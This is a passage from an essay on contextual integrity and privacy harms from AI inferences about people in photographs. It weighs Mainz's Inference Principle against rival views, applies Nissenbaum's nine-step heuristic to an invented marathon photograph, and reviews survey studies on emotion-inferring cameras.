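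She argues for this position by analogy. Diesel fuel and ammonium nitrate fertiliser are ordinary products that people can combine into a bomb, and nobody would defend the bomb on the ground that its ingredients are harmless. Whether a thing is morally acceptable does not simply follow from whether its parts are. Sometimes, though, a judgement about the product leads to new rules for the ingredients. In 2011 the US government proposed registering people who buy more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate, though it did not propose banning sales. Pressure to restrict the use of Social Security numbers similarly grew after people saw how the numbers enabled identity fraud.

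Stricter rules for photographs are therefore compatible with Nissenbaum's view, but they need a separate justification. For example, a city might restrict photography at the door of a cancer clinic but not on railway platforms. Nissenbaum admits that her position also has a drawback, since evaluators may find no established norm for the new flow.

### Pixels and other data primitives

The theory applies less readily lower down the chain. A data primitive is raw recorded data, such as an electrical pulse or a pixel, that has no social meaning until someone interprets it. Nissenbaum compares it to an impression in wet sand. A walker who comes closer sees that it is a footprint, probably a man's. A skilled tracker might see that the man was running or had a limp, or even recognise the size 10 foot of an escaped prisoner. Norms about who may know what apply to the prisoner's identity, and perhaps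 to the limp, but not to the uninterpreted impression.

The same goes for a mouse click, which may be an order for shoes or a search for syphilis on a medical website. CI requires an information type that people understand, such as "diagnosis" or "address", and a primitive does not have one. One manufacturer's automatic lighting and heating system for large buildings recorded only temperature, light and motion. Those readings could show where people were in the building, and a list of office numbers could help to show who they were, but the manufacturer insisted to researchers that privacy had no place in the design because the sensors recorded nothing else.

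Nissenbaum argues that theories of privacy as secrecy or control only postpone this problem. They seem to avoid it because a person can withhold or control her data without knowing what it means. But nobody claims an absolute right over all of their data, so defenders of these theories also have to explain which data matters and why, and they can only do so in terms of what the data means. Consent has the same problem, because a person who cannot tell what her data reveals has not really chosen to reveal it.

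The difficulty hardly arises when a VLM chatbot answers in plain words. Anyone can understand the sentence "She may be pregnant", and its subject and information type are obvious. The model has already interpreted the pixels, and a norm about pregnancy can apply to the answer. In this respect the chatbot is easier for CI to handle than Target's software, which could work with scores that no customer ever saw.

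The difficulty remains for the processing that happens before a system gives an answer, and for systems that never give one. The operator receives a picture, turns it into lists of numbers and may keep both before anyone knows what a later model could infer from them. Nissenbaum also warns that machine learning can sort people by their vulnerabilities without using any concept. An advertising screen could, for instance, learn to show certain offers to faces with certain patterns of pixels. If those patterns occur in exhausted people, the screen exploits their exhaustion even though the system has no label such as "tired". An evaluator would first have to find out what the patterns mean.

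*AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* (Ogbogu, 2026), a student essay that applies CI to language models, gives the example of a Reddit post that complained about waiting for a "hook turn", from which GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne. Before anyone asked, the model was able to infer the writer's city but contained no record of it that the writer could have inspected or deleted. The essay concludes that oversight should examine what models can infer as well as what companies store. CI can evaluate the answer once somebody receives it, but an unused capability has no subject or recipient.

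Nissenbaum's group has proposed adding *Origin Privacy* to the theory for such cases. Its rules restrict information by where it came from and how it was processed, instead of by its type, topic or subject. The group argues that rules based on topic have become unstable because it is hard or impossible to guarantee that data does not reveal a sensitive topic. For example, a railway might rule that nothing derived from its platform cameras may leave the safety office. Staff could follow this rule without knowing whether the footage reveals illness, and it would cover pixels, lists of numbers and written conclusions.

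Rules based on where information came from suit an organisation that controls its own records. They would be less effective against the man on the platform, whose phone isn't part of such a system. An answer about the woman also has several origins, since it depends on her photograph and the model's training data. Once the man repeats the answer to a friend, the friend can't tell where it came from. People also care about what others learn about them, as well as where they learn it.

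### Mainz's Inference Principle

The proposals so far rest on the assumption that an inference can violate privacy. Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, denies this for a large class of cases. Under his Inference Principle, someone who obtained information legitimately, meaning without doing moral wrong, may infer anything she likes from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

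In Mainz's main example, Smith tells Tom on the phone that he is on dialysis at home and sends pictures of himself connected to the machine. Tom is a doctor and knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have kidneys that do not work properly. Smith does not know this and would not want Tom to know about his kidneys. Tom infers from the two facts that Smith's kidneys do not work properly. According to Mainz, Tom has not violated Smith's right to privacy, because Smith told him one fact and he learned the other from the textbook.

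In a second example, a computer draws the inference. Jones tells his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, technical details about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on publicly available data and finds that owners of this truck are very likely to vote Republican. He asks the computer about the politics of Jones, who would rather keep them to himself, and it answers correctly. Mainz again finds no violation.

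The principle depends on the argument that if a situation is unobjectionable and every step from it is unobjectionable, then so is the outcome. Mainz takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Mainz finds it hard to see how a wrong could appear at the end of a process that contained none.

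The weak point in Mainz's argument is that the inference is itself one of the steps, and the two sides dispute whether it is innocent. Nissenbaum's bomb-maker also buys every ingredient lawfully, but he does wrong when he mixes them. Some harm may not belong to any single step. *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* describes how data brokers continually reassemble information about people from public records, commercial sources and inferred associations, and attributes the harm to this combining. Mainz therefore needs a separate reason to think that inferring is innocent.

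He finds one in the nature of thought. If Tom wronged Smith by drawing the conclusion, then merely having a thought can violate someone's rights, which many philosophers reject. They would say that a person with racist thoughts violates rights when he discriminates, but not simply by thinking. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly held that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him". In her view, the violation must lie in how someone came to know it, for instance by spying or eavesdropping.

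This argument is persuasive about the man on the platform if he only looks at the woman and wonders whether she is pregnant. It is less persuasive about a company whose computers analyse her picture, because stopping them would not restrict anyone's thoughts. Mainz uses the example of Tim's computer to argue that even readers who believe thoughts can wrong people should accept the principle for machines, since Tim merely reads an output and forms a belief. Mainz's reply defends Tim's belief, but not his decision to run the analysis. To defend that decision, Mainz has to rely on the innocence of the steps and on the reader's sense that Tim did nothing wrong.

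The principle is narrower than it first appears, partly because it covers only inferences from information that the reasoner got legitimately. Mainz takes no side on what makes acquisition legitimate and concedes that companies have acquired much of their data illegitimately. A supporter of CI could therefore accept the principle and still object that the operator got the photograph, or the model's training data, improperly. Mainz also allows that Tom might have obtained the information by deception if he had asked about the dialysis because he knew what it implied and knew that Smith did not. Tom's plan to draw an inference would then help to make his acquisition of the information illegitimate. The man on the platform deceived nobody, but he too might have taken the picture only to find out something that the woman had not chosen to tell him.

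Mainz also stipulates that the inference is correct. He mentions the view that spreading false beliefs about people can violate their privacy, but finds it strange. The inference in his dialysis case is reliable because he sets aside the remote chance that someone is on dialysis for another reason. A guess at grief or pregnancy from a casual photograph can easily be wrong, and the principle does not cover a woman whose employer wrongly hears that she is pregnant. Nissenbaum, by contrast, includes harm to the "unlucky false positives and false negatives" among the harms that data processors should have to prevent.

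### Samaritans Radar and unintended disclosure

Mainz mainly argues against a view from Rumbold and Wilson's *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018), which begins with a real service that inferred distress. In 2014 Samaritans, a British and Irish charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline, launched a web app called Radar. When a Twitter user signed up, Radar scanned the public tweets of everyone that user followed for signs of emotional distress or suicidal thoughts. If it found any, it alerted the user that the tweet's author might be having a hard time. Radar monitored people without notifying them or asking for their consent.

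Samaritans said that all the tweets were public, so "user privacy is not an issue". Within a couple of days, opponents had started a petition, arguing that Radar breached people's privacy by processing sensitive information about their mental health. The charity suspended the app and took it offline permanently nine days after the launch. In CI terms, the followers could already read the tweets, but Radar gave them a new type of information, a judgement about a person's state of mind.

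Rumbold and Wilson trace the charity's reasoning to Thomson. She argued that a person who leaves a private picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it has waived her right over it, even if she did so absent-mindedly. They reply that nobody can waive a right by accident, just as someone who leaves the keys in her car has not given the car away. So, they argue, a person who publishes one fact keeps her right over a second fact that others can infer from it, if she did not mean to reveal the second fact and would not have wanted to.

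They test this on Annabel, an imaginary actress who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. To promote medical research, she posts her DNA online under her name, unaware that it reveals the disorder. A researcher notices and tells the newspapers. Most people would say that he wronged her. In a second case, Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and deduces the disorder from her stories, but tells no one. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes, too, infringes her right if he knows she wants to keep the matter private and makes any effort to work it out.

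Rumbold and Wilson soften this conclusion in three ways. First, people have no duty to avoid inferences they cannot help drawing. A guest who tastes a friend's bad coq au vin, for example, immediately infers that the friend did not spend the summer training as a chef. Second, an infringement may be justified, as when a man tells his family that his sister has lost her job so that they can support her. Third, the duty covers only what a person has reason to think the other wanted to keep private. They would therefore let researchers use tweets to detect flu but not suicidal thoughts, since flu carries no stigma and the users were already writing about their symptoms.

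By this standard, the other passengers do nothing wrong when they notice that the woman on the bench is crying. The man's case is closer to Holmes's deliberate effort than to the taste of the stew. He had to take a picture, upload it and type a question, and he has good reason to think that a stranger would want to decide for herself who learns she is pregnant.

Mainz replies that if consent is an act of communication, people can sometimes give it without meaning to, so accidental waivers are not absurd. He finds it much harder to accept that Holmes violates a right in his own head. He also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view would demand too much of Tim. If Tim knew in advance what pickup trucks reveal and could not help drawing the conclusion, he would have to look away before Jones parked or put his fingers in his ears when Jones talked about the truck. He might also have a duty not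 to take an introductory logic course.

These examples are effective against a duty to control one's thoughts, but the man could easily fulfil a duty not to upload a stranger's picture. A more serious problem with Rumbold and Wilson's view is its "reason to think" standard, which they admit is somewhat vague and can fail minorities. An Orthodox Jewish woman may regard a photograph of her uncovered hair as highly private, while a neighbour unfamiliar with the custom has no reason to suspect it. A chatbot's operator knows even less about the people in its users' pictures.

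Mainz also considers inferences about people who disclosed nothing themselves. For example, Facebook might infer someone's politics from her friends' posts, even if she has no account. He replies that everyone draws such conclusions in daily life. If Facebook acts wrongly, it may be because it uses the inference to manipulate voters or because it took her details from her friends' phones without her consent. The woman on the platform is in a similar position. She chose to sit on the bench, but the associations between her posture and pregnancy come from other people's pictures and captions.

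Those other people probably did not wrong her. Munch and Mainz discuss a man who publishes his genetic risk of heart disease and thereby reveals that his identical twin has the same risk. They think this may be a special case. They argue that a duty is fair only if people can in principle discover the facts that create it. Someone who once captioned a selfie "exhausted" could hardly have foreseen what a model would later infer about a stranger. If the guess about the woman wrongs her, the responsibility lies more with those involved in the request.

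### Statistical evidence and the X-ray

Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, a dissertation on the morality of privacy, argues that privacy rights plausibly limit statistical inferences too, although many people feel that a statistical guess is less invasive than spying because it only shows what is likely. Such inferences go from "most Fs are Gs" and "this person is an F" to "this person is probably a G". The conclusion may be false even when both premises are true, but it is better than a random guess.

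Munch compares prediction to using an X-ray device to see inside someone's locked safe, which clearly violates her privacy. If statistics revealed the contents equally well, he sees no good reason to treat the prediction as harmless merely because it is a prediction. This directly challenges the innocent steps, since the predictor starts from facts that anyone may have. Mainz acknowledges that he can't fully answer the argument in his article. He suggests that his principle explains why people commonly object to the X-ray but not to the statistics: the statistician obtained his starting information legitimately.

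The comparison is most convincing when the prediction is about as reliable as the X-ray. A system that linked the woman's face to a prescription she had posted might come close to that reliability. Guessing that she is pregnant because her hand is on her stomach is more like shaking the safe and listening. The guess may harm her just as much if others believe it, but that harm comes from their trust in a poor guess and can occur without any secret being revealed.

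### If inferring is permitted but telling is not

Acquiring evidence about someone and passing it on can be separate wrongs. Munch gives the example of someone who blurts out a secret they promised to keep. The speaker does wrong, but the listener, who only heard it, does not. Rumbold and Wilson make the same distinction between appropriating information and disseminating it. Someone could therefore accept Mainz's principle in full, since it concerns only drawing the inference, and still hold that nobody should tell a third party what they have inferred.

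Much of CI's argument still holds under this compromise. The man may look at the woman and wonder whether she is pregnant. If he tells his friends or her employer that she is, there is a sender, a recipient and a type of information, so the theory applies as usual. We can also judge the priest at the party for what he said, regardless of what anyone concludes from it.

The chatbot's answer is the harder case. If Holmes told the man what was wrong with the woman, he would be passing on what he had inferred. The operator of an online chatbot does much the same when its computers receive the picture and return a conclusion, which is a separate flow within the same request. Someone who sees the chatbot as a tool would object that the man told himself, as Tim did with his own computer. This objection is strongest if the man runs a downloaded model on his own laptop. No second party is then involved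 until he repeats the answer, so there is no flow, and CI in its strict form does not apply. Only the broader reading, in which norms also limit what people may find out, still does.

A ban on telling would also miss a company that acts on an inference without telling anyone. Target could profit from knowing that a customer was pregnant by sending the right coupons to her alone. A railway company could likewise silently move passengers who looked ill to the end of a queue. Mainz grants that a company may wrong people by how it uses an inference, though he would not call the inference itself a privacy violation. Such cases are one more reason to add the recipient's use of the information to CI's five parameters, as Datta urged.

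## How would the test judge an actual request?

An evaluator who treats a chatbot's answer as an information flow can assess it with the CI heuristic, a nine-step procedure from Nissenbaum's 2010 book. She compares the new practice with entrenched norms and then evaluates the difference morally. In *Position*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) reviewed nine studies that apply CI to language models and found that none used the heuristic. Eight also treated privacy as preventing leaks, sharing as little as possible or obeying the law, rather than as appropriate flow.

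### The nine steps

In plain words, the evaluator does the following:

1. Describe the new practice as a set of information flows.
2. Identify the social context at a familiar level, such as healthcare, and note any narrower context inside it, such as a teaching hospital.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the entrenched norms that apply and note where the practice departs from them.
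6. Decide whether there is a prima facie violation.
7. Consider who might suffer harm or lose freedom, and how the practice affects power, justice, equality and democracy.
8. Consider how the practice affects the goals and values of the context itself, and what the harms from step 7 mean in the light of those goals.
9. Recommend for or against the practice.

Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024), in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, turn these steps into questions for researchers who use interviews. In step 2, they identify the information type and the activities and purposes that make up the context. For step 4, they suggest completing the sentence "This information flow is fine IF...". One of their interviewees would give a doctor exercise data if the doctor "specifically needs it for my care", so the transmission principle is need. Another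 did not mind a doctor knowing but disliked "it being in a file", so the principle is that nobody should record the information.

In the current version of the heuristic, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, the analysis ends at step 6 if the flow conforms to the relevant norms. The evaluator continues to steps 7 and 8 only if the flow breaches a norm or no norm covers it.

### Three flows from one photograph

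The following case is invented. During a city marathon on a hot day, a newspaper posts photographs of the race on its website. One shows a woman at the roadside, bent over, pale and crying. She is wearing a race number, but the caption does not name her. Several people upload the picture to a chatbot and ask about her.

The comparison naturally starts at the roadside, where spectators could see her before anyone published a picture. Three further information flows follow from that scene.

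| Parameter | At the roadside | Newspaper to public | User to provider | Model to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A runner | The same runner, unnamed | The same runner, perhaps now named | The same runner, perhaps as an employee or policyholder |
| Sender | The runner, by being in view | The newspaper | The user | The provider, through its model |
| Recipient | Spectators, other runners, race staff | Anyone who visits the website | The company that runs the model | The user |
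| Information type | Her appearance | Her appearance, fixed in a picture | The picture, the question and anything the user adds | A description or a state inference |
| Transmission principle | Mutual sight, for as long as she is there | Publication as news, without asking her | Terms that the user accepted | On request, without her knowledge |
| Changed from the roadside | – | Sender, recipient, transmission principle | Sender, recipient, transmission principle, sometimes information type | Sender, recipient, transmission principle, and information type if the answer is an inference |

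The newspaper publishes the picture in the context of journalism. Runners in a city marathon expect photographers, and newspapers often print pictures of exhausted athletes, so this flow probably conforms to an existing norm. Some editors would still hesitate to print a picture of a woman in tears. Legality would not settle the question, because, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note, photographing someone on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy. If the picture did breach a norm, the newspaper could appeal to the purposes of journalism. That appeal would be stronger if the picture illustrated a report on organisers who had run out of water than if it appeared in a gallery of suffering faces.

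Even if the newspaper acted properly, the later flows need their own assessment because, as Nissenbaum writes, "public" does not mean "up for grabs". Zimmer relied on the same point when he applied the nine steps to a release of data from the dating site OkCupid. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish graduate student, had collected the profiles of nearly 70,000 users, including their usernames and their answers to questions about sex and drugs, and put them online for other researchers. When asked whether he had anonymized the data, Kirkegaard replied, "No. Data is already public." Zimmer concluded that the release broke the norms under which people had filled in their profiles, and that it neither benefited them nor served the site's purposes.

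The marathon photograph is a smaller matter than the OkCupid case in that it concerns one woman, whom the newspaper did not name. But her complaint is stronger in one respect, because OkCupid's users had typed the answers that Kirkegaard copied, whereas she has told nobody that she is ill.

The user's upload gives the provider the woman's picture even if the model then refuses to answer. She has no relationship with the provider. If the user adds "This is Anna from our accounts department", the provider also learns her name and where she works. The closest precedent is perhaps the photographic laboratory, where customers used to hand over films with strangers in the background and expected to get the prints back. A provider that deletes the picture after answering behaves somewhat like the laboratory. If the provider keeps the picture to train later models, there may be no settled norm, and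 the question passes to steps 7 and 8.

The model's answer is the flow that most people would worry about, but it is not obvious who sends it. Kumar and colleagues list this among CI's unsolved problems. Nissenbaum allows individuals, groups and companies to be actors, and Kumar and colleagues think it logical to add technologies. The alternative in the table, treating the provider as the sender, is more practical because a company has a role, can owe duties and can change how its product works. It also makes it easier to see whose interests the system serves. Participants at the 2026 symposium on CI worried that calling an AI system an "agent" can hide this, according to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider.

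### Six people ask about the same woman

In the table below, six people ask about the same photograph. Five ask what is wrong with her, and the answer being judged is "She may have heat illness". The other, a blind reader, asks only for a description. The verdicts assume that the askers are honest about who they are, which a model can seldom check. The norms are plausible assumptions that surveys could correct.

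In the last column, "firm" means every plausible choice of context leads to the same verdict. "Depends on context" means people could reasonably choose different contexts and reach different verdicts. "Open" means the steps show what to weigh but don't settle the verdict.

| Asker | Context and matching norm | Prima facie breach? | Result after weighing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-aid volunteer at the race | Healthcare: responders may learn what they need to know to help | No, if the norm covers anyone who alerts a responder | In favour, while help can still reach her | Firm |
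| Her employer | Work: health information comes from the employee, or from a doctor with her agreement | Yes | Against | Firm |
| An insurer | Insurance or healthcare: the customer discloses, or agrees to the release of her records | Yes | Against | Firm for a guess from one picture; depends on context if the inference is reliable |
| Blind reader | News: readers may know what the published picture shows | No | In favour of a description | Firm |
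| Curious stranger | News: readers may discuss what they see. Everyday life: strangers do not pry into each other's health | No in the first context, yes in the second | In favour in the first, unclear in the second | Depends on context; open in the second |
| The woman herself | Healthcare: people may ask about their own symptoms | No | In favour | Firm as to privacy |

**The first-aid volunteer.** People generally accept that patients share sensitive health information with emergency services in confidence, an example that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu take from Nissenbaum. The runner did not send the information herself, but a spectator who told the volunteer that she looked ill would be helping her, and the chatbot's answer could too. A strict reader of Nissenbaum's 2010 book would still find a prima facie violation, because she wrote that a change in actors, information types or transmission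 principles is enough to flag a practice, and a software company is a new actor. Under the current version, the analysis can end at once if the norm covers anyone who alerts a responder. The strict reader would continue to steps 7 and 8 and approve the answer there, because the runner needs help and healthcare exists to provide it.

This approval depends on the need being real. If the volunteer asks the same question the next day, when the runner has gone home, he has no more claim to an answer than any other reader. The approval also covers only the answer, not what the chatbot's provider does with the picture and the question. The norm of confidence between patients and responders does not obviously extend to the provider, so storing them might breach that norm even though the volunteer did nothing wrong. An answer that is acceptable on privacy grounds may also be unsafe to rely on. A chatbot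 that replied "She is probably just tired" could delay treatment, and the volunteer would do better to go and look at the runner.

**The employer.** In her 2019 article, Nissenbaum says health professionals should keep patients' information from prospective employers, as well as from advertisers, curious onlookers and the press. Ogbogu likewise uses the doctor and the employer as examples of a proper and an improper recipient of the same facts. An employer who questions a chatbot may get the kind of information that medical confidentiality would have kept from him, even though no doctor is involved.

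The employer may have a serious reason for his interest. Suppose the woman called in sick on Friday and the employer, seeing the picture on Sunday, wonders whether she was ill. He can still ask her or request a doctor's certificate. Either would give her a chance to explain, and the certificate would usually rest on more than a picture. The chatbot gives him a guess that she cannot respond to because she does not know about it. In step 7, his power over her income also counts against the flow. In step 8, the guess does little for the purposes of work, since a few minutes at the roadside in the heat are poor evidence of how well she does her job.

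The verdict would change if the employer were standing by the course and wanted to know whether to call an ambulance, because he would then be acting as a rescuer. That temporary role would not justify keeping the information for Monday's staff meeting.

**The insurer.** Kumar and colleagues examined a similar case by interviewing 54 people about Fitbit fitness trackers. The interviewees accepted that patients may choose to tell doctors about their exercise when the doctors need to know. Sending tracker data automatically to a doctor or an insurer departed from this norm, because it shared much more detail and left people little chance to explain the figures. One interviewee's tracker recorded dozens of flights of stairs that nobody had climbed, because the air pressure changed during a hurricane. Others feared that insurers would penalise people for poor sleep or too little running. Kumar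 and colleagues concluded that trackers should not send data to insurers automatically, but that patients should be free to discuss their data with a doctor.

The insurer in the marathon case has a weaker claim than the one in the Fitbit case. A Fitbit wearer at least chose to wear the device and could take it off, whereas the runner did nothing to give an insurer medical information. One picture taken on a hot day is also weak evidence of her future health, so the guess would not even help the insurer set a fair price.

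If the inference were reliable, the choice of context would matter more. The purpose of healthcare is to treat the sick, and raising a woman's premium because she looked ill could keep her from treatment. In commercial insurance, one purpose is arguably to match premiums to risks, and a reliable sign of illness would help insurers do that. Kumar and colleagues found the same conflict in their case, where doctors used the information to provide care and insurers used it to decide what to pay for.

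**The blind reader.** A sighted reader sees at a glance that the woman is bent over and crying. People who describe images for blind audiences have norms for conveying this. The University of Illinois' *Learning To See* tells describers to say "he's clenching his fist" rather than "he is furious". The University of Hawaii's *AD Conventions (Principles)* also advises them to describe only what they see, without interpreting it. A model that followed this advice could say that a woman with a race number is bending over at the roadside, her face is pale and she is crying.

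Refusing to say this would give a blind reader less than the newspaper gave everyone else, which is unfair under step 7. The people in the pictures may not object much. *Up to a Limit?* (Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues, 2018) found that bystanders were more willing to share some kinds of personal information with visually impaired people.

If the model adds, unasked, that the woman may have heat illness, the argument for describing the picture does not cover the addition. That argument was that blind and sighted readers should have equal access to the picture, and a diagnosis goes beyond what sighted readers received. Kumar and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a patient volunteering information and a doctor asking for it are two flows or one flow under two transmission principles. That question applies here too, but the blind reader's case does not require an answer.

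The **curious stranger** is the hardest of the six cases because the context is uncertain. If he is a newspaper reader discussing the news, the norms are relaxed. He might remark over breakfast that the heat seems to have got to the runner, and nobody would accuse him of violating her privacy. If he is a stranger asking about another stranger's health, he breaches the ordinary norm against prying.

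The second description leads to steps 7 and 8, which give no clear result. His curiosity is a slight interest. The harm to an unnamed woman may also be slight if he reads the answer and tells no one, though he might be able to find her name by checking her race number against the published results. The purposes of the context support protecting her, since people can go about in public more freely if they do not have to account for how they look. But Nissenbaum gives no rule for how much this should count when so little is at stake on either side.

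She acknowledged part of the difficulty in 2019, writing that new technologies change too fast for evaluators to keep working through the steps one by one, and that the heuristic's mechanics need revision. In *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, Prégent (2025) goes further and argues that CI cannot assess technologies that severely disrupt established practices.

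When the runner uploads her own picture and asks whether she has heat illness, she is the subject and sender of the picture and the recipient of the answer. Kumar and colleagues discuss a similar flow, in which Fitbit notifies wearers of a possible irregular heartbeat and encourages them to contact a doctor. They think this fits the existing norm because the wearer decides whether to take the matter further.

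Norms sometimes restrict what people may learn about themselves. Nissenbaum cites an American health privacy rule under which a healthcare provider needs a psychiatrist's approval before showing patients their own psychotherapy notes. No comparable norm applies to a runner asking about her symptoms. She should still consider whether she wants the chatbot's provider to keep the picture. The chatbot may also give her poor medical advice, but that would not violate her privacy.

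### Four answers to the same question

The verdict also depends on the model's output. Suppose the curious stranger asks the model what is wrong with the woman, and it could give any of four answers.

"She is crying" describes what the newspaper photograph has already shown the stranger, and the model's words add almost nothing to it. The answer clearly passes the test.

"She is distressed" goes a little further, and people who describe images professionally disagree about it. The accessibility writer Joe Clark advises describers to mention obvious emotional states but not invisible mental states such as reasoning or motives. He reports that some describers would mention only the frown or grimace, while others would also name a clearly visible emotion. By the stricter norm, the answer includes too much. But a newspaper caption might call her "a distressed runner" without anyone objecting.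 The verdict therefore depends on whether the stranger's question belongs with news reporting or with a practice that leaves interpretation to the audience.

"She may have heat illness" changes the information type from appearance to health. Giving this answer is acceptable for the volunteer, unacceptable for the employer and unsettled for the stranger. The case for giving it to the stranger is that the condition is temporary and related to the event the newspaper is covering. Readers of a story about a hot marathon will wonder how the heat affected the runners.

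"She may be depressed" has no such connection. Depression usually outlasts a race, and a runner may cry at the roadside because of cramp or disappointment. Nissenbaum notes that people may consider information about mental disorders more sensitive than most other medical information, and so allow fewer parties to have it, under stricter conditions. No norm of news reporting or everyday life entitles a stranger to this guess about a private person. Steps 7 and 8 don't support the answer either, because a photograph like this is hardly evidence of depression, and people could go on associating her with it if the stranger repeated the guess. The answer clearly fails the test for the stranger, the employer and the insurer, and also for the volunteer, who can help a runner in the heat without it.

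Accuracy affects these verdicts, but it is not one of the five parameters, so an evaluator has to decide where to consider it. Kumar and colleagues consider it at step 6. They argue that people expect information used in medical decisions to be accurate, so sending unreliable data into healthcare may itself breach a norm. An evaluator could instead wait until step 7 and count mistakes among the harms. But then, if the stranger is merely discussing the news, a poor guess about heat illness passes step 6, and the analysis ends before anyone has considered the harm of a mistake. The guess might not pass if accuracy is considered at step 6, though readers of the news probably expect less accuracy from each other than patients expect from doctors.

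A more accurate model would make only some requests more acceptable. It would help the volunteer, who needs to know whether the runner is in danger. But it would also give the employer more reliable knowledge of something he had no right to know, so the woman would have even more reason to object.

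## What norms do people hold about such inferences?

The verdicts on the marathon photograph relied on assumed norms, such as the norm that an employer learns about an employee's health from her or her doctor. Researchers can check such assumptions by asking people. In the American studies described here, participants accepted ordinary cameras much more readily than software that infers health or emotion, and their answers varied with who would receive the inference and what it was for. None of these studies asked about a private person who gives a stranger's photograph to a VLM, so they provide only indirect evidence about that case.

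### Vignettes and prompts

A question such as "Do you mind software inferring your emotions?" leaves respondents to imagine who receives the inference and under what conditions, and each may imagine something different. A factorial vignette survey supplies those details in short scenarios, or vignettes, which researchers create by varying the features of a template. For the platform case, the template might be "A stranger uploads a photograph of you to a chatbot and asks whether you are pregnant." Researchers could replace the stranger with a paramedic or an employer, and "pregnant" with "crying" or "depressed". Three askers and three questions make nine vignettes. Researchers can compare ratings of two vignettes that differ only in the asker to see how much the asker matters, and with enough ratings they can use a regression to estimate the effect of every feature at once. Roemmich and Andalibi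 note in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* that respondents may also find it difficult to exaggerate their concern while the details keep changing.

People usually answer vignettes at a desk, about situations they may never have been in. The experience sampling method reduces this problem by sending short questions to people's phones during the day, while they are in the kind of place the questions are about. In *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) combined this method with scenarios whose features varied as in a factorial survey.

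### Cameras in everyday places

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues had 123 people in Pittsburgh use a phone app that tracked their location for ten days. When a participant stopped at a place such as a shop, gym or hospital, the app asked them to confirm where they were and then described a way in which that place might use video cameras. After answering two questions to check that they had read the description, they reported how surprising and how comfortable they found the practice, whether they would want to be notified of it, and whether they would allow or deny it. Each evening they explained their answers. Participants responded to 2,328 scenarios in total, about 19 each. The practices were hypothetical, but participants answered 68% of the questions within 15 minutes, when they were probably still at the place or had just left it.

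Ordinary surveillance cameras, with no software analysing the footage, were the baseline and surprised participants least. Participants would have allowed them in close to 70% of responses and were "very uncomfortable" in fewer than 10%. At the other extreme, participants would have allowed an employer to evaluate productivity with facial analysis in barely 20% of responses. They reported the most surprise and the least comfort about that use and attendance tracking, and considerable surprise and discomfort about health predictions.

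The regression compares the odds of refusal, meaning refusals divided by acceptances. The table gives the results for six uses that involve analysing people's emotions.

| Use of the cameras | Odds of refusal, as a multiple of the odds for ordinary surveillance |
|---|---|
| Predicting health from visits to places to eat | 29 |
| Predicting an employee's productivity | 23.5 |
| Sending identified customers offers based on their reactions to goods | 16 |
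| Rating staff by customers' emotions, without identifying the customers | 7 |
| Predicting health from medical visits | 7 |
| Measuring visitors' engagement at places such as cinemas and museums | 2.6 (not statistically significant) |

The ratio of 23.5 compares the odds of refusal, not the percentages of people who refused. From the raw percentages, the odds were about 0.43 for ordinary surveillance (30 to 70) and 4 for productivity (80 to 20), a ratio of about nine. The regression's figure is higher because it adjusts for the venue and for each participant's general readiness to refuse. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 29 runs from roughly 9 to 92, and only 23 responses concerned visitors' engagement.

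Even so, the range is wide for uses that rely on the same kind of inference. Zhang and colleagues' two health scenarios involved insurers and hospitals respectively, and participants often objected to the recipient. "I don't like sharing data with health insurance companies," one wrote. This supports the distinction between the insurer and the first-aid volunteer in the marathon case.

Anonymity reassured people less than the researchers had expected. Offers tailored to a customer's estimated race or ethnicity, without identifying the customer, had a ratio of 16, compared with 6.5 for offers aimed at identified individuals. Three of the ten participants the researchers interviewed regarded the anonymous version as profiling. Editors and chatbot operators therefore can't assume that people will accept an inference about a woman just because she is unnamed.

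Participants were much less likely to refuse at bus stops and railway and metro stations than at large public places such as stadiums, with a ratio of 0.23. This may not favour the man on the platform, because participants were judging station cameras, which many people expect to find there for security, and not another passenger's phone. Even for ordinary surveillance, 60% wanted notice at least the first time they encountered it at a venue, and the woman on the bench would have received none. Wanting notice had almost no correlation with refusing (0.05), so people may accept a flow and still object to not knowing about it.

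### Emotion inferences at work and in healthcare

Roemmich and Andalibi asked two samples of people how comfortable they would be if an employer or a healthcare provider used software to detect their emotions. The first sample, of 300 American adults, matched the national population by age, sex and race. The second had 385 people, each of whom was a person of colour, had experienced mental illness or belonged to a gender minority. Roemmich's CV lists the study as a manuscript under review.

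Every participant rated 56 scenarios on a scale from 0 (very uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable). The scenarios combined two contexts, work and healthcare, with 14 purposes and two kinds of input. The software analysed either images or video of a person's facial expressions, or what the person said or wrote and how they said it. Purposes included diagnosing mental illness early, detecting a risk of self-harm and developing a chatbot that could provide therapy. The transmission principle stayed almost constant, as participants were to assume that they had consented and that the recipient would keep the information indefinitely and, unless otherwise stated, not pass it on.

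Average comfort was about 32.5 for work and 50 for healthcare, with almost no difference between the samples. Consent did not make people comfortable with an employer inferring their emotions. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers for *Emotion AI at Work* and likewise found that participants saw the technology as a deep violation of privacy. The gap of about 17 points between work and healthcare is what CI would predict, because the same information goes to a different recipient in a different sphere of life. Some of the manuscript's charts appear to show lower comfort in healthcare, but they plot the regression's estimates for a respondent who scores zero on trust, privacy concern and the perceived sensitivity of emotional information, so the plain averages better reflect what people answered.

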